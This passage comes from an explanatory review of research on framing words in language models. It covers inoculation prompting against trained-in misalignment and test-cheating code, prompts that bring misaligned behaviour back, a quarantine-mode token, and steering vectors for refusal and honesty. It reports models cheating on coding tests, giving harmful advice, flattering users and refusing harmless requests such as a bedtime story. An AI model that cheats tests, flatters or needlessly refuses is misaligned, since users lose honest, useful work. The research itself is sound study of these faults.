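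For the Reddit replies, stronger wording helped. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" reduced hostility more than "Write a harassing response". A request for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API" did not work, even though Wichers and colleagues used a moderation API to measure hostility. For the restaurant reviews, the prompts that most precisely specified which reviews to rate higher did best, and prompts that named the wrong topic did much worse.

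An inoculation prompt can work even if it has a low elicitation score. No prompt made the untrained Qwen2 model write cheating code, but all four inoculation prompts reduced the cheating it learned. With two of them, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though every training example cheated. An example of a cheating solution, used in place of an instruction, also elicited no cheating in Mixtral but worked well during training.

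Wichers and colleagues think the rule failed for Qwen2 because it was a base model with no training in following instructions. This explanation may be incomplete, since the same base model apparently responded to requests for hostile replies. Difficulty may also matter, because cheating convincingly on a coding test takes more skill than writing a hostile reply.

### Traits that no prompt brings out

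Riché and colleagues chose three cases in which no prompt reliably elicited the unwanted trait, and inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods tested in them. In the first, the training answers were French text in a cipher, and the model was meant to learn the French without the cipher, which it could not write on request. In the second, the unwanted trait was hate speech, which the model refused to produce. The third used a base model that followed instructions unreliably, and the unwanted trait was sycophancy.

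Their alternative replaces the words with an adapter, which adds numbers to the model as AntiPaSTO's does. They train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone and freeze it. With it attached to the model, they train a second adapter on the mixed data, then discard the first. Like an inoculation prompt, the frozen adapter supplies the trait, so training pushes the second adapter less towards learning it. This suppressed the trait in all three cases. In the cipher experiment, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though this training included no ordinary French words.

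Framing words can still help produce the examples used to train an adapter. In one experiment on misalignment, Riché and colleagues prompted another model to rewrite 5,000 ordinary answers to be badly misaligned. A developer whose own model refuses prompts containing a framing word may therefore be able to use that word with a different model.

The adapters' advantage over prompting is less certain outside these cases. Averaged over nine experiments, they gave the best trade-offs between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one, but the margins of error were wide.

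### How the trait comes back

An inoculated model may still show the trait when something in a later prompt resembles the training prompt. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt and found that "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also brought it back to some extent.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which prompts would re-elicit misaligned behaviour after inoculation prompting. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful advice, using the same "malicious, evil" prompt. Averaged over the five sets, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the training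 prompt restored.

They then tested many other system prompts and measured how closely each one resembled the training context in two ways. One was the cosine similarity between the model's hidden state just before its answer and the average hidden state over the training prompts. The other used a separate model to compare the meaning of the two system prompts as text. They repeated the experiment with models inoculated against capital letters. The rank correlations with how often the trait returned were:

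| Trait and model | Similarity of hidden states | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Hidden states were the better predictor each time. The text measure did especially poorly on capital letters, possibly because Kwon and colleagues included prompts that discourage capitals in the test. Such a prompt shares most of its words with "You always capitalize your responses" but has the opposite meaning. Kwon and colleagues also chose the layer with the highest hidden-state correlation and made no similar adjustment to the text measure, although they report using a separate set of prompts to choose the layer.

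The correlation does not show that similar hidden states cause the trait to return, because a prompt such as "You give bad advice" both resembles the training context and asks for harm directly. A developer could still use the measure to save work by running the model once on each of many likely system prompts and generating full answers only for those closest to the training context. This requires access to the hidden states, and the evidence covers only two traits in one family of models.

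Inoculation has other drawbacks. Wichers and colleagues found that two of the six models they tested followed requests for the unwanted behaviour more readily after inoculation than after ordinary training on the same data. In preliminary tests, the protection also weakened as training went on. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers, Riché and colleagues warn that a prompt naming a bad strategy can lead the model to try that strategy more often.

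### Clean examples under negated prompts

Riché and colleagues found that a prompt that negates the inoculation prompt can also bring the trait back. "You are not malicious" still contains the word that accompanied every bad answer in training, and ordinary inoculation never pairs that word with a good answer.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) supply those good answers through stratified inoculation prompting, which needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They give the clean examples various other prompts, such as neutral ones, unrelated statements and negations of the unwanted trait, including one that directly negates the inoculation prompt. The remaining examples keep the inoculation prompt. In the main version, 5 percent of the examples are clean, and the program repeats them until they make up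 a quarter of the training data.

The experiments tested this on six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One aimed to teach the model French but not the use of capital letters, and another to teach it to give advice suited to different conditions without the dangerous medical content. The unwanted trait appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation under unrelated and negated prompts in all six experiments, and the models retained more of the wanted trait on average. Emergent misalignment was also lower in the three experiments with harmful advice.

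Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the improvement. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them just as often but kept the inoculation prompt on every example, the results were better than with ordinary inoculation but worse than with the stratified version. Without the repetition, varied prompts reduced the unwanted trait more on average than a single "helpful assistant" prompt. The mixture included the negations in all of these comparisons, so their separate contribution is unknown.

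Misclassifying bad answers as clean made the unwanted trait appear considerably more often, whereas giving some clean examples the inoculation prompt did little harm. A developer should therefore label an example clean only when confident that it is.

A user can still bring out the trait by asking for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this response by also including clean answers under the inoculation prompt. When half of the examples with that prompt had clean answers, the trait appeared about half as strongly under it. In another version, they made the inoculation prompt apply only when a password was present. The trait was then much weaker with a wrong password or none, and a developer could remove the password from users' messages before the model received them.

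### Invented tokens instead of English words

An English word such as "malicious" already has associations, and later prompts can evoke them by accident. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) instead tried a new token that meant nothing until they taught the model its meaning. It named a "quarantine" mode in which an AI may misbehave so that researchers can study it. Developers can also block the model from writing the token, so that it can't enter the mode by itself.

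Researchers started with Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters. Before any chat training, they trained it on 300 million tokens of invented documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents described AI systems that behaved badly in quarantine mode and behaved well otherwise. After teaching the model to hold conversations, they trained it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. They then removed the quarantine token and tested the model.

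The misalignment rate on questions about risky advice was 21 percent, compared with 49 percent for a model without the documents. On broader tests it was 17 percent, compared with 41 percent. A model that received the same system prompt but had never seen the documents showed no improvement, so the improvement came from the learned meaning of the unusual string. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' results for Alice and for the meaningless string.

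Plain English prompts worked better than the token. O'Brien and colleagues also tested ordinary inoculation prompting, using 64 paraphrases of a prompt describing an assistant that deliberately gives dangerous advice. The model trained this way gave less risky advice than the one trained with the token, showed about as little broad misalignment, and learned more of the harmless writing styles in the data, such as answering in German. The token's benefits also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.

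The token also did not prevent the trait from returning. Prompts similar in meaning to the quarantine prompt increased misalignment even without the token. The documents had to explain the token in ordinary language, as a special training context in which an AI sets aside its safety rules. The model may therefore have linked the bad behaviour to that description as well as to the token.

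## Building word contrasts from a dictionary and a language model

In the methods described so far, a person or a language model has to think of the undesired word. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary to find it instead. Given a target word such as "bank", the program finds related words such as "treasury", which the paper calls source words. It then builds a steering vector that moves a model from the source word to the target. After "The government moved public reserves to the", the unsteered model writes "treasury" and the steered one writes "bank".

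Most of Wang and colleagues' experiments concern nouns like these rather than ways of behaving, though they also tried the method on refusal and honesty. The method is still relevant to framing words because it picks the undesired word by rule and can use several at once.

### Finding a word's neighbours

WordNet, a database that Princeton University started in 1985, groups English words into sets that share one meaning and gives each set a short definition. A word with several meanings belongs to several sets. Links between noun sets record which things are kinds of other things.

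Wang and colleagues chose 15 common nouns as targets, from "airport" to "ambiguity". Each has one dominant meaning, which accounts for at least 70 percent of its uses. Starting from that meaning, the program follows at most two links, to broader terms, narrower terms, terms with the same parent and parts of the same whole. It ranks the words it finds by path similarity:

similarity = 1 / (1 + d)

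Here d is the number of links on the shortest path between two meanings. A dog is a kind of canine, so "dog" and "canine" are one link apart and score 0.5. "Dog" and "wolf" are two links apart, through "canine", and score 0.33. Two words in the same set score 1.

The words closest to the target are often synonyms, which provide no contrast, and some useful words are further away. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, therefore rates each candidate from 1 to 5 on three criteria: whether it belongs to the same subject area as the target, whether its meaning is distinct, and whether someone guessing from clues might confuse the two. "Treasury" meets all three for "bank". The words that GPT-4o rated most useful had a similarity of around 0.4, which puts them one or two links from the target.

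The program averages the three ratings, so a word can fail one criterion and still score well. For example, ratings of 5, 5 and 2 average 4. Wang and colleagues considered using the lowest rating instead, but that would have removed more than half of the candidates for abstract targets such as "luck". The final lists contain near-synonyms, such as "treachery" for "betrayal" and "instructor" for "teacher", and a vector from one of those pairs has little difference in meaning to capture.

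### Clues for "bank" and "treasury"

GPT-4o next writes clues for both words, as in a guessing game. One pair of lists was:

| Clues that fit | Words |
|---|---|
| Both | money, finance, institution |
| Only "bank" | deposit, teller, mortgage, account |
| Only "treasury" | bonds, reserve, fiscal, government |

One prompt contains a line such as "Guess the word from these clues:", followed by the shared clues and the "bank" clues. The other replaces the "bank" clues with the "treasury" clues. The program runs the model on both prompts, takes the hidden state at the last token of each and subtracts one from the other. The shared clues make both prompts about finance, so that subject should mostly cancel out. The result should represent what separates a bank from a treasury, though it may also include the broader difference between private customers and the state.

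For each pair of words, GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists. Four filters reduce these to about 130 pairs, and the program averages the differences from the pairs that remain.

| Filter | What it rejects | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Clues that are either word or a variant of it, such as "banking"; clues with a path similarity above 0.7 to either word; 28 vague words such as "thing"; lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens | The clues give the answer away, or the vector captures the length of the list |
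| Check by GPT-4o | Pairs that fail any of six yes-or-no questions in any of three rounds | One list drifts to another subject, such as railway clues in a contrast between "airport" and "harbour", or the lists differ in style |
| Separability test | Contrasts that a simple classifier can't detect in the model's hidden states | The model being steered does not register the difference |
| Removal of duplicates | Pairs whose target lists overlap by more than 85 percent | Near-copies count many times in the average |

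The separability test measures AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random "bank" list above a random "treasury" list. Guessing gives 0.5, and the filter requires at least 0.70.

The path-similarity rule rejects only exact synonyms, because its limit is 0.7 and the formula gives two meanings a score of 1 if they are the same and at most 0.5 if they are not. Wang and colleagues illustrate the rule with "belief" and "trust", which they say score 0.86, but the formula cannot produce that score for any whole number of links. They also kept "trust" as a related word for "belief", although 0.86 is above the limit.

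It is also unclear how the separability test removes individual pairs. One AUC describes a whole collection of lists, so it could be used to reject the contrast between "bank" and "treasury" altogether but not to identify the bad lists within it. Yet Wang and colleagues include the test among the stages that cut 500 pairs to 130.

### How well the word vectors steer

To test the vectors, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write unfinished sentences of several kinds, 50 of each kind per target. For the vector from "treasury" to "bank", some sentences suggested a bank, some suggested a treasury, and some had nothing to do with either, such as "She booked a routine vaccine appointment at the local". GPT-4o then compared the endings with and without steering, scoring the change towards the target as 0 (none), 1 (partial) or 2 (clear). The average scores on Llama 3.1 8B were:

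| What the sentence suggests | Embedding baseline | Vector from one source word | Vector from five source words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.43 | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| A source word | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| A related word not used as a source | – | – | 0.59 |
| Something unrelated | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The highest scores, in the top row, are the least informative. Wang and colleagues kept a sentence only if the model ended it with the intended word in at least three of five tries. In the top row, the model would therefore usually have written "bank" without steering, so steering could change little. The high scores there suggest that the judge credited endings that merely fitted the target.

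Sentences that suggest a source word are the real test of steering. They averaged 0.66, so at least a third showed no change towards the target, even if every success was only partial. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the effect reliable. Results varied by word, from 0.44 for "ambiguity" to 0.94 for "negligence".

The vectors raised perplexity on unrelated text by only 0.08 with one source word and 0.11 with five. Adarsh and colleagues found that perplexity can fail to reflect changes in qualities such as formality and ambiguity, so these small increases do not rule out other side effects.

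The filters seem to help. The separability test is the most valuable, though its workings are the least clear. Without it, the score on sentences that suggest a source word fell from 0.66 to 0.44. The score fell to 0.57 without GPT-4o's check, to 0.61 without the fixed rules and to 0.64 without the removal of duplicates.

The embedding baseline is easy to beat. It takes the difference between the numbers that represent each word before the first layer and adds it at layer 11, where the hidden states have already been through many steps of processing. It raised the perplexity of unrelated text by 1.42. A plain instruction would have been a harder baseline to beat. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a comparison of steering methods, includes two kinds of instruction: a fixed sentence that names the concept, and a short text that a language model writes about it. Wang and colleagues tested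 neither, although Wu and colleagues had found prompting to be the strongest method for similar concepts.

### Several source words for one target

Wang and colleagues report that when the model was about to write "lender", a vector built from "treasury" alone tended to shift the output to another related word instead of "bank". They therefore built a vector for each of five source words ("treasury", "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund") and averaged them.

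For the three illustrated targets, "bank", "clinic" and "guilt", the separate vectors had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4, even though all the vectors for a target lead to the same word. The paper does not explain these values in detail, but simple arithmetic can account for them, because each vector combines a move towards the target with a move away from a different source word.

Suppose the first number in a hidden state rises as the model moves towards "bank", the second as it moves away from "treasury" and the third as it moves away from "lender". The two vectors might be (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3). Their dot product is 4 and each has a length of √13, so the cosine is 4/13, or about 0.31, even though both contain the same push towards "bank". In practice that push would differ somewhat too, because GPT-4o writes new clues for "bank" each time it changes the source word.

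Averaging the vectors keeps the part they share and shrinks the rest. If each of five source words has a vector with a 2 for the push towards "bank" and a 3 in an entry of its own, the average is 2 followed by five entries of 0.6. The length of everything other than the push towards "bank" drops from 3 to 1.3, so the cosine between the vector and a pure push towards "bank" rises from 0.55 to 0.83.

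If the "bank" side stays fixed, averaging "bank minus treasury", "bank minus lender" and so on gives the same result as subtracting the average of the neighbours from "bank". Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) had already tried a broader subtraction in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. They averaged the hidden states for texts of the wanted kind and subtracted the average for all the training texts, which removes the need to name an opposite. For "bank", though, subtracting such a broad average would probably leave the general subject of finance in the vector. Subtracting neighbours from the same subject area helps to cancel it.

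The measured gain is harder to interpret than the arithmetic, because the test sentences changed along with the vectors. The score on sentences suggesting a source word rose from 0.66 for one-word vectors to 0.79 for five-word vectors. Each one-word vector was tested on sentences for its own source word, while the five-word vectors were tested on sentences for all five. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar rise, from 0.61 to 0.72, with the same change of test.

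Wang and colleagues also claim that the averaged vector works on related words it was not built from. It scored 0.59 on these in Llama and 0.56 in Qwen, well above the scores for unrelated text. They report no score for a one-word vector on the same sentences, so we can't tell how much of this comes from averaging. One of their examples of an unused word is "mortgage", which is among the clues for "bank" in the lists above.

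For all 15 targets, the Llama score on these new words is 75 percent of the score on the five source words, to within rounding. For the embedding baseline, the proportion is 70 percent for all 15. Scores from separate sets of sentences would normally vary more, and in Qwen the proportion ranges from 67 to 86 percent. Wang and colleagues do not comment on this uniformity, so the Qwen results are the safer evidence until someone explains it.

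### From nouns to refusal and honesty

For behaviours, Wang and colleagues chose the source words themselves. They contrasted "refusal" with "comply", "explain" and "roleplay", and "honest" with "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". The second set covers both flattery and evasion, which are different ways of failing to be honest, as in the novelist's question earlier.

WordNet could not easily have supplied these words. According to the documentation for Wn, a software library for reading WordNet, only nouns and verbs have a hierarchy of kinds. The program's usual search relies on that hierarchy, so it cannot get from an adjective such as "honest" to any other word, including a verb such as "hedge". Many framing words are adjectives and would have the same problem.

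The path-similarity rule also caused trouble by rejecting sensible clues, such as "truthful" for "honest", so Wang and colleagues switched it off for behaviours. These rejections are puzzling, since two adjectives with different meanings have no path between them and should score 0. The program may be calculating something other than the published formula.

About 165 pairs of lists survived for each pair of words. Some of the clues for the source words were:

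| Contrast | Clues for the source word |
|---|---|
| honest / sycophantic | agree, exactly, brilliant |
| honest / sidestep | complex, nuanced, depends |
| honest / hedge | perhaps, might, arguably |

The clues for "honest" include "actually", "no", "wrong" and "mistaken". Someone might use these words to contradict a false claim, but they describe honesty in general much less well. The clues for "refuse" against "explain" include "refuse" and "explain" themselves, which the fixed rules should have removed.

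Wang and colleagues compared their averaged vector with one from Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses pairs of multiple-choice answers. For each behaviour, they tested 120 prompts where the model should refuse or correct the user and 100 where it should help or agree. GPT-4o scored how clearly each reply showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 2. Higher scores are better for harmful requests and false claims, and lower scores for ordinary requests and reasonable opinions.

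| Method | Refusal: harmful requests | Refusal: ordinary requests | Honesty: false claims | Honesty: reasonable opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| AutoLexSteer, three source words | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

AutoLexSteer did better on both counts. It increased needless refusals by 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the older method. In one example, Contrastive Activation Addition made the model refuse to write a bedtime story about a friendly dragon because fire-breathing creatures might upset young readers, while with AutoLexSteer the model wrote the story.

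A difference in strength alone would not easily explain this, since a stronger push usually raises both the wanted and the unwanted score. The choice of layer might explain it, but Wang and colleagues do not say how they set the layer and strength for the older method. They also do not report results for one source word at a time. The advantage could therefore come from the clue lists, from averaging three contrasts, or from better settings.

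The honesty test is also narrow. The model was supposed to agree with easily accepted opinions, such as that clean drinking water matters for public health. A true claim that sounds false would better show whether the vector promotes accuracy or only contradiction. The prompts included no questions with uncertain answers, where an honest reply should contain "perhaps" or "might". A vector that steers away from hedging could make those replies worse.

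### GPT-4o as author and judge

GPT-4o rated the source words, wrote the clues, checked them, wrote many of the test prompts and scored the results. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judge models favour models trained on text from the same judge or a closely related model. The risk is probably smaller here, because GPT-4o's clues were used only to set a direction, not to train the steered model. But a judge that associates honesty with "actually" may give higher scores to replies that begin that way. Wang and colleagues print three steered replies to false claims, and all three contain a correction of this kind.

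Three graduate students checked 200 of the judge's scores without knowing which system had produced each text. After Wang and colleagues reduced the scores to success or failure, the judge agreed with the majority of the students 87 percent of the time. All 200 scores came from the noun experiments, so the check does not cover refusal or honesty. Using several judges from different companies would have been a simple precaution. Feng and colleagues did this for their personality vectors and got similar scores from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models.

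Wang and colleagues describe the behavioural results as preliminary, which is fair for two behaviours in one model with 8 billion parameters.

### Earlier automatic methods

They are less cautious in calling AutoLexSteer the first fully automated process for building steering vectors. The 2025 persona-vector method, which Lu and colleagues used for their 240 traits, already needed only a trait's name and description. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) starts from just a name, such as "playful", and uses Claude Sonnet 4 to write the description too.

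*HyperSteer* (2025) does not need a contrast at all. It trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a written instruction and the hidden states of the model being steered. Training this network takes a lot of compute, but afterwards a new vector needs only a new instruction.

AutoLexSteer automatically chooses contrasting nouns from a dictionary and builds the contrast from clues. For behaviours, it is less automatic than the persona-vector method because a person has to choose the source words.

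AutoLexSteer has one practical advantage over the method in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, which required the model to write 2,400 answers for each trait and a judge to score them. For three source words, AutoLexSteer needs the model to read about 1,000 short lists of clues and write nothing, although GPT-4o has to produce and check the lists first. This might help with words that a model refuses to act on, such as "evil" for gpt-oss-20b, because the model might still process a list of clues for the word in a way that yields a usable vector. Wang and colleagues did not test such a word.

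## Testing candidate words and choosing them for a task

A dictionary or a language model can supply dozens of candidate words in a few minutes. Choosing among them takes longer, because a word that helps with one task can harm another and the best score is usually partly due to chance.

### A procedure for comparing words

The following steps work for a plain instruction, and with small changes for the other uses of framing words:

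1. Collect examples of good, bad and borderline answers on the real task.
2. Gather candidate words from people who know the task, from a thesaurus and from several language models.
3. Put every candidate into the same template, and include a version with no framing word.
4. Score each version for the target behaviour, the quality of the work and off-target effects.
5. Choose a word using one set of items.
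6. Test the chosen word and the version without a word on new items, and report those results.

The examples come first because they show which fault the word has to correct, such as flattery in the novelist's chatbot. A developer can also use them to check that a judge model scores answers as a person would.

Asking for synonyms in context helps to avoid the wrong sense of a word. *Conceptizer* (2026) gives Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B a sentence with one word marked, and each model lists up to 15 single words that could replace it. The prompt specifies loose synonyms as well as close ones, because a third model filters the lists afterwards. It also excludes direct antonyms, so a developer who needs an undesired word must ask for one separately.

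A model's suggestions still need testing. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers taught the model Gemma an invented word for a way of answering and asked it for five synonyms. They put each synonym into the sentence "Give me a ___ answer" and measured how much of the invented word's intended effect it produced. With "honest", that template produces "a honest answer", and the grammatical error could affect the result. The template "You are ___" avoids this problem because it has no article before the blank.

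A fixed template makes the comparison fair, but the result may hold only for that template. Developers can check this with little extra work by testing the best two or three words in a second template. Keeping the three kinds of score separate also helps. Steering F1, for example, combines intended and unintended changes in one number, which can hide why a word did badly. Setting limits in advance, such as a maximum loss of accuracy, stops a developer from relaxing the standard for a favourite word.

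The other uses of framing words change what counts as a candidate:

| Where the words act | What to compare | What to keep fair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Single words | Template and model settings |
| Contrastive decoding | Pairs of words | The search for the best α for each pair |
| Steering vector | Pairs of words | The search for the best layer and strength for each pair |
| Training data | Words or pairs, with a training run for each | Examples, length of training and random seeds |

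Training a model for every candidate is expensive, so a developer choosing an inoculation prompt can first rank the candidates by elicitation strength.

### Screening traits and keywords

Quick screening rules can shorten a list of candidates, but some remove very little. When Lu and colleagues built vectors for 240 traits, they kept a trait if at least ten pairs of system prompts produced scores that differed by 50 or more on their 100-point scale. They wrote only five pairs of prompts per trait, so "pair" probably means two answers to the same question, one under each prompt.

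If they asked the same 240 questions as for roles, each trait had 1,200 such pairs of answers. A trait could then pass with a difference of 50 in ten pairs and none in the rest, which averages less than half a point. Their later analysis has 240 components for Qwen and Llama and 239 for Gemma, which suggests that the filter removed only one trait, and only for Gemma. A developer choosing between words would need a stricter rule, such as a difference of 50 in at least half of the pairs.

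*Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) filters individual answers instead of whole traits. An answer is kept only if GPT-4.1 mini scores it at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for coherence. The coherence requirement matters because an incoherent answer can still express a trait strongly.

Another check is whether several models suggest the same words as a person. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted keywords for five reasoning strategies, such as going back to correct a mistake. One researcher read 100 answers that Qwen3-8B had written to competition problems and collected 50 passages for each strategy, which took three to four hours in all. From the 20 most frequent words in each collection, the researcher picked those most closely tied to the strategy.

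The words chosen for the strategy of restating and interpreting the problem were "problem", "question", "statement", "reads" and "says". Fang and colleagues then gave three other models a description of this strategy and five example passages, and asked each for ten keywords. The lists from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each included three of the five chosen words, and the list from DeepSeek-V3.2 included four, but none included "reads".

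This agreement is modest because each model had ten attempts at five words and the test covered only one strategy. GPT-4o also suggested "assume", which the researcher had listed under a different strategy. The exact list may not matter much, though, because Fang and colleagues still found useful features inside the model using words that were not on the original list.

Agreement on keywords also doesn't show that the words control the behaviour. When Fang and colleagues raised the logits of the keywords, the reasoning showed more of the intended strategy in 41 percent of tests on competition mathematics, compared with 76 percent when they steered with a feature from a sparse autoencoder. In one example, raising the logits made the model write "another", but the model kept checking its answer as before.

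The keywords were still useful for screening, reducing 65,536 features to 143 in one model and 357 in the other, counting all five strategies. Fang and colleagues then ranked these features on 50 responses with GPT-4o as the judge, and tested the best ones on 400 other responses with three judges voting. Adding judges for the final test would be sensible with framing words too.

### Searching for wording automatically

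Automatic prompt search replaces a fixed list of candidates with a program that proposes new wordings and keeps the ones that score better. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a widely tested example. The program starts with a simple prompt, a set of training examples and a separate validation set, then works as follows:

1. Score the starting prompt on every validation item and put it in a pool.
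2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on three training examples.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the answers, their scores and any written feedback, and have it write a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three examples. If it scores higher than the old one, score it on every validation item and add it to the pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

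In step 2, the program sometimes picks a prompt that doesn't have the best average score. Suppose the model answers validation items 1, 2 and 3 correctly with prompt A, only item 4 with prompt B, and items 1 and 2 with prompt C. The program drops C because A does at least as well on every item and better on one. It keeps B because no other prompt works on item 4, and it picks A three times as often as B because A leads on three items. The search can then build on an unusual prompt that would be rejected on its average score.

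The approach paid off on Qwen3 8B. Over four tasks, it raised the average by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always developed the best prompt so far. The averages over all six tasks were:

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| MIPROv2, an earlier search method | 58.7 | 47.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 65.2 | 54.9 |

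The gains were uneven. On Qwen3 8B, the score for questions that require several documents rose from 42 to 62, but the score for following exact instructions rose only from 36.9 to 38.6. Reinforcement learning did better on a mathematics competition, with 38 percent correct compared with 32 percent.

For Qwen3 8B, a search took between 1,839 and 7,051 runs of the system per task, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. The searches on GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 for all six tasks, or about $14 each. Most of the runs were used for validation rather than for finding improvements. Testing 20 framing words on 200 items takes 4,000 runs, so a simple comparison of words can take about as many runs as a full search.

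However, the search does not isolate the effect of framing words. In one task, it turned a one-line instruction to write a search query into a long guide with examples and advice on what to look for. The language model that rewrites the prompts is instructed to include specific facts about the task, so much of the gain may come from added information, as with the prompt-refining agent described earlier. This would also explain why prompts found with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 62.0, since facts about a task should help most models, while the effect of a framing word can differ greatly between them.

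Agrawal and colleagues also searched for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. A prompt with stray facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins reduced its accuracy on competition mathematics from 76 to 10 percent. Most of the answers ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the trivia had ruined the model's reasoning, so it helps to read some failed answers before deciding that a word harms reasoning.

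*BayesPO* (2026) searches for better prompts by replacing individual words. It uses the model's gradients to suggest replacements, which requires access to the model's internals. It accepts some replacements at random, including some that make the prompt worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Several searches run side by side, and some are more likely than others to accept a change that makes the prompt worse.

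On the task of giving the second letter of a word, accuracy rose from 10 to 63 percent after the search changed "extract" to "generate", but the search also changed other parts of the prompt. Accuracy rose from 90 to 99 percent on forming plurals and fell from 12 to 11 percent on finding synonyms. The search can also leave odd text in a prompt. The new prompt for plurals ends with a question about whether there is a way to confirm that the task is complete.

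Working out afterwards which words helped is difficult. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) estimates how phrases added by search programs affect different kinds of task. Phrases such as "make sure to" and "do not" appeared to lower scores slightly on multi-step questions, but only before the researchers adjusted for having run 15 tests. They also grouped "concisely" and "briefly" with "avoid", so the analysis cannot isolate the effect of "concisely". Some phrases that looked like instructions to reason were only labels inside worked examples.

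### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose that 20 framing words are equally good, and that each produces a satisfactory answer half the time. If a developer tests them on 200 items, the standard error of each word's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. Some words will score above 50 percent by luck and others below. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score 1.87 standard errors too high, or about 6.6 points. The developer would report nearly 57 percent for a word that works 50 percent of the time.

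This bias is often called the winner's curse. Choosing the top word does no harm here, because all 20 are equally good. But it is a mistake to report its winning score, or to conclude that the word helped because that score beat the plain prompt's.

The errors are rarely independent, because all the words face the same items. An easy set raises every score, which doesn't affect which word wins. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, therefore separate the error that candidates share from the error that belongs to each one. For equally good words and answers that are either right or wrong, their formula reduces to

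average overstatement ≈ κ × √(q / 2n)

Here n is the number of items, q is the share of items on which two words give different results (one right and one wrong), and κ depends on the number of words. It is 1.03 for 4 words, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. With 20 words and 200 items, the formula gives:

| Share of items on which two words differ | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 50% (independent errors) | 6.6 points |
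| 20% | 4.2 points |
| 10% | 3.0 points |
| 4% | 1.9 points |

Testing all the candidate words on the same items reduces the bias from picking the top scorer, but it doesn't remove the error that the scores share. If the 200 items happen to be unusually easy, every reported score will be too high. This shared error is as likely to make scores too low as too high, whereas picking the top scorer inflates its reported score on average.

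When some words really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is genuine. According to Hu and Tang's model, the genuine share is

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the words' true quality and e is the standard error that belongs to each word. If s is 2 points and e is 1.6, the share is 61 percent. A word that scores 5 points above the average candidate is then probably about 3 points better.

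When a test is very small, less of the winner's lead may hold up on other items. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and checked the rewrites on held-out items. When they picked the winner using 16 items, it kept only 1 to 51 percent of its lead over the other candidates on other items, depending on the model and task.

Reusing the same items over many rounds of search adds to the problem. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the final prompt's score on the selection items was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. When they ran GEPA and MIPROv2 with 16 validation items, the validation scores overstated the gains by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2. Agrawal and colleagues reported their results on separate test items, so their scores given earlier avoid this particular bias.

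A larger selection set made the scores more accurate but did not always lead to a better prompt. It increased the real gains on TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, but not on school mathematics. Stricter rules for accepting a new prompt did no better over a whole search than keeping whichever prompt scored higher.

Hu and Tang therefore recommend testing the starting and final prompts on items not used in the search. Using 64 such items removed the bias on average, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. A developer looking for a gain of 2 points needs a much larger test. If the two prompts give different results on 10 percent of items, the standard error of the gain is about 2.2 points with 200 items and 1 point with 1,000.

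Regrouping the original items is not a substitute for testing on new ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that a model doesn't learn from the items when a developer compares prompts, so a given prompt will normally produce the same answers however the items are grouped. The results are biased because the developer used those answers to choose the prompt.

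### How one trait affects different tasks

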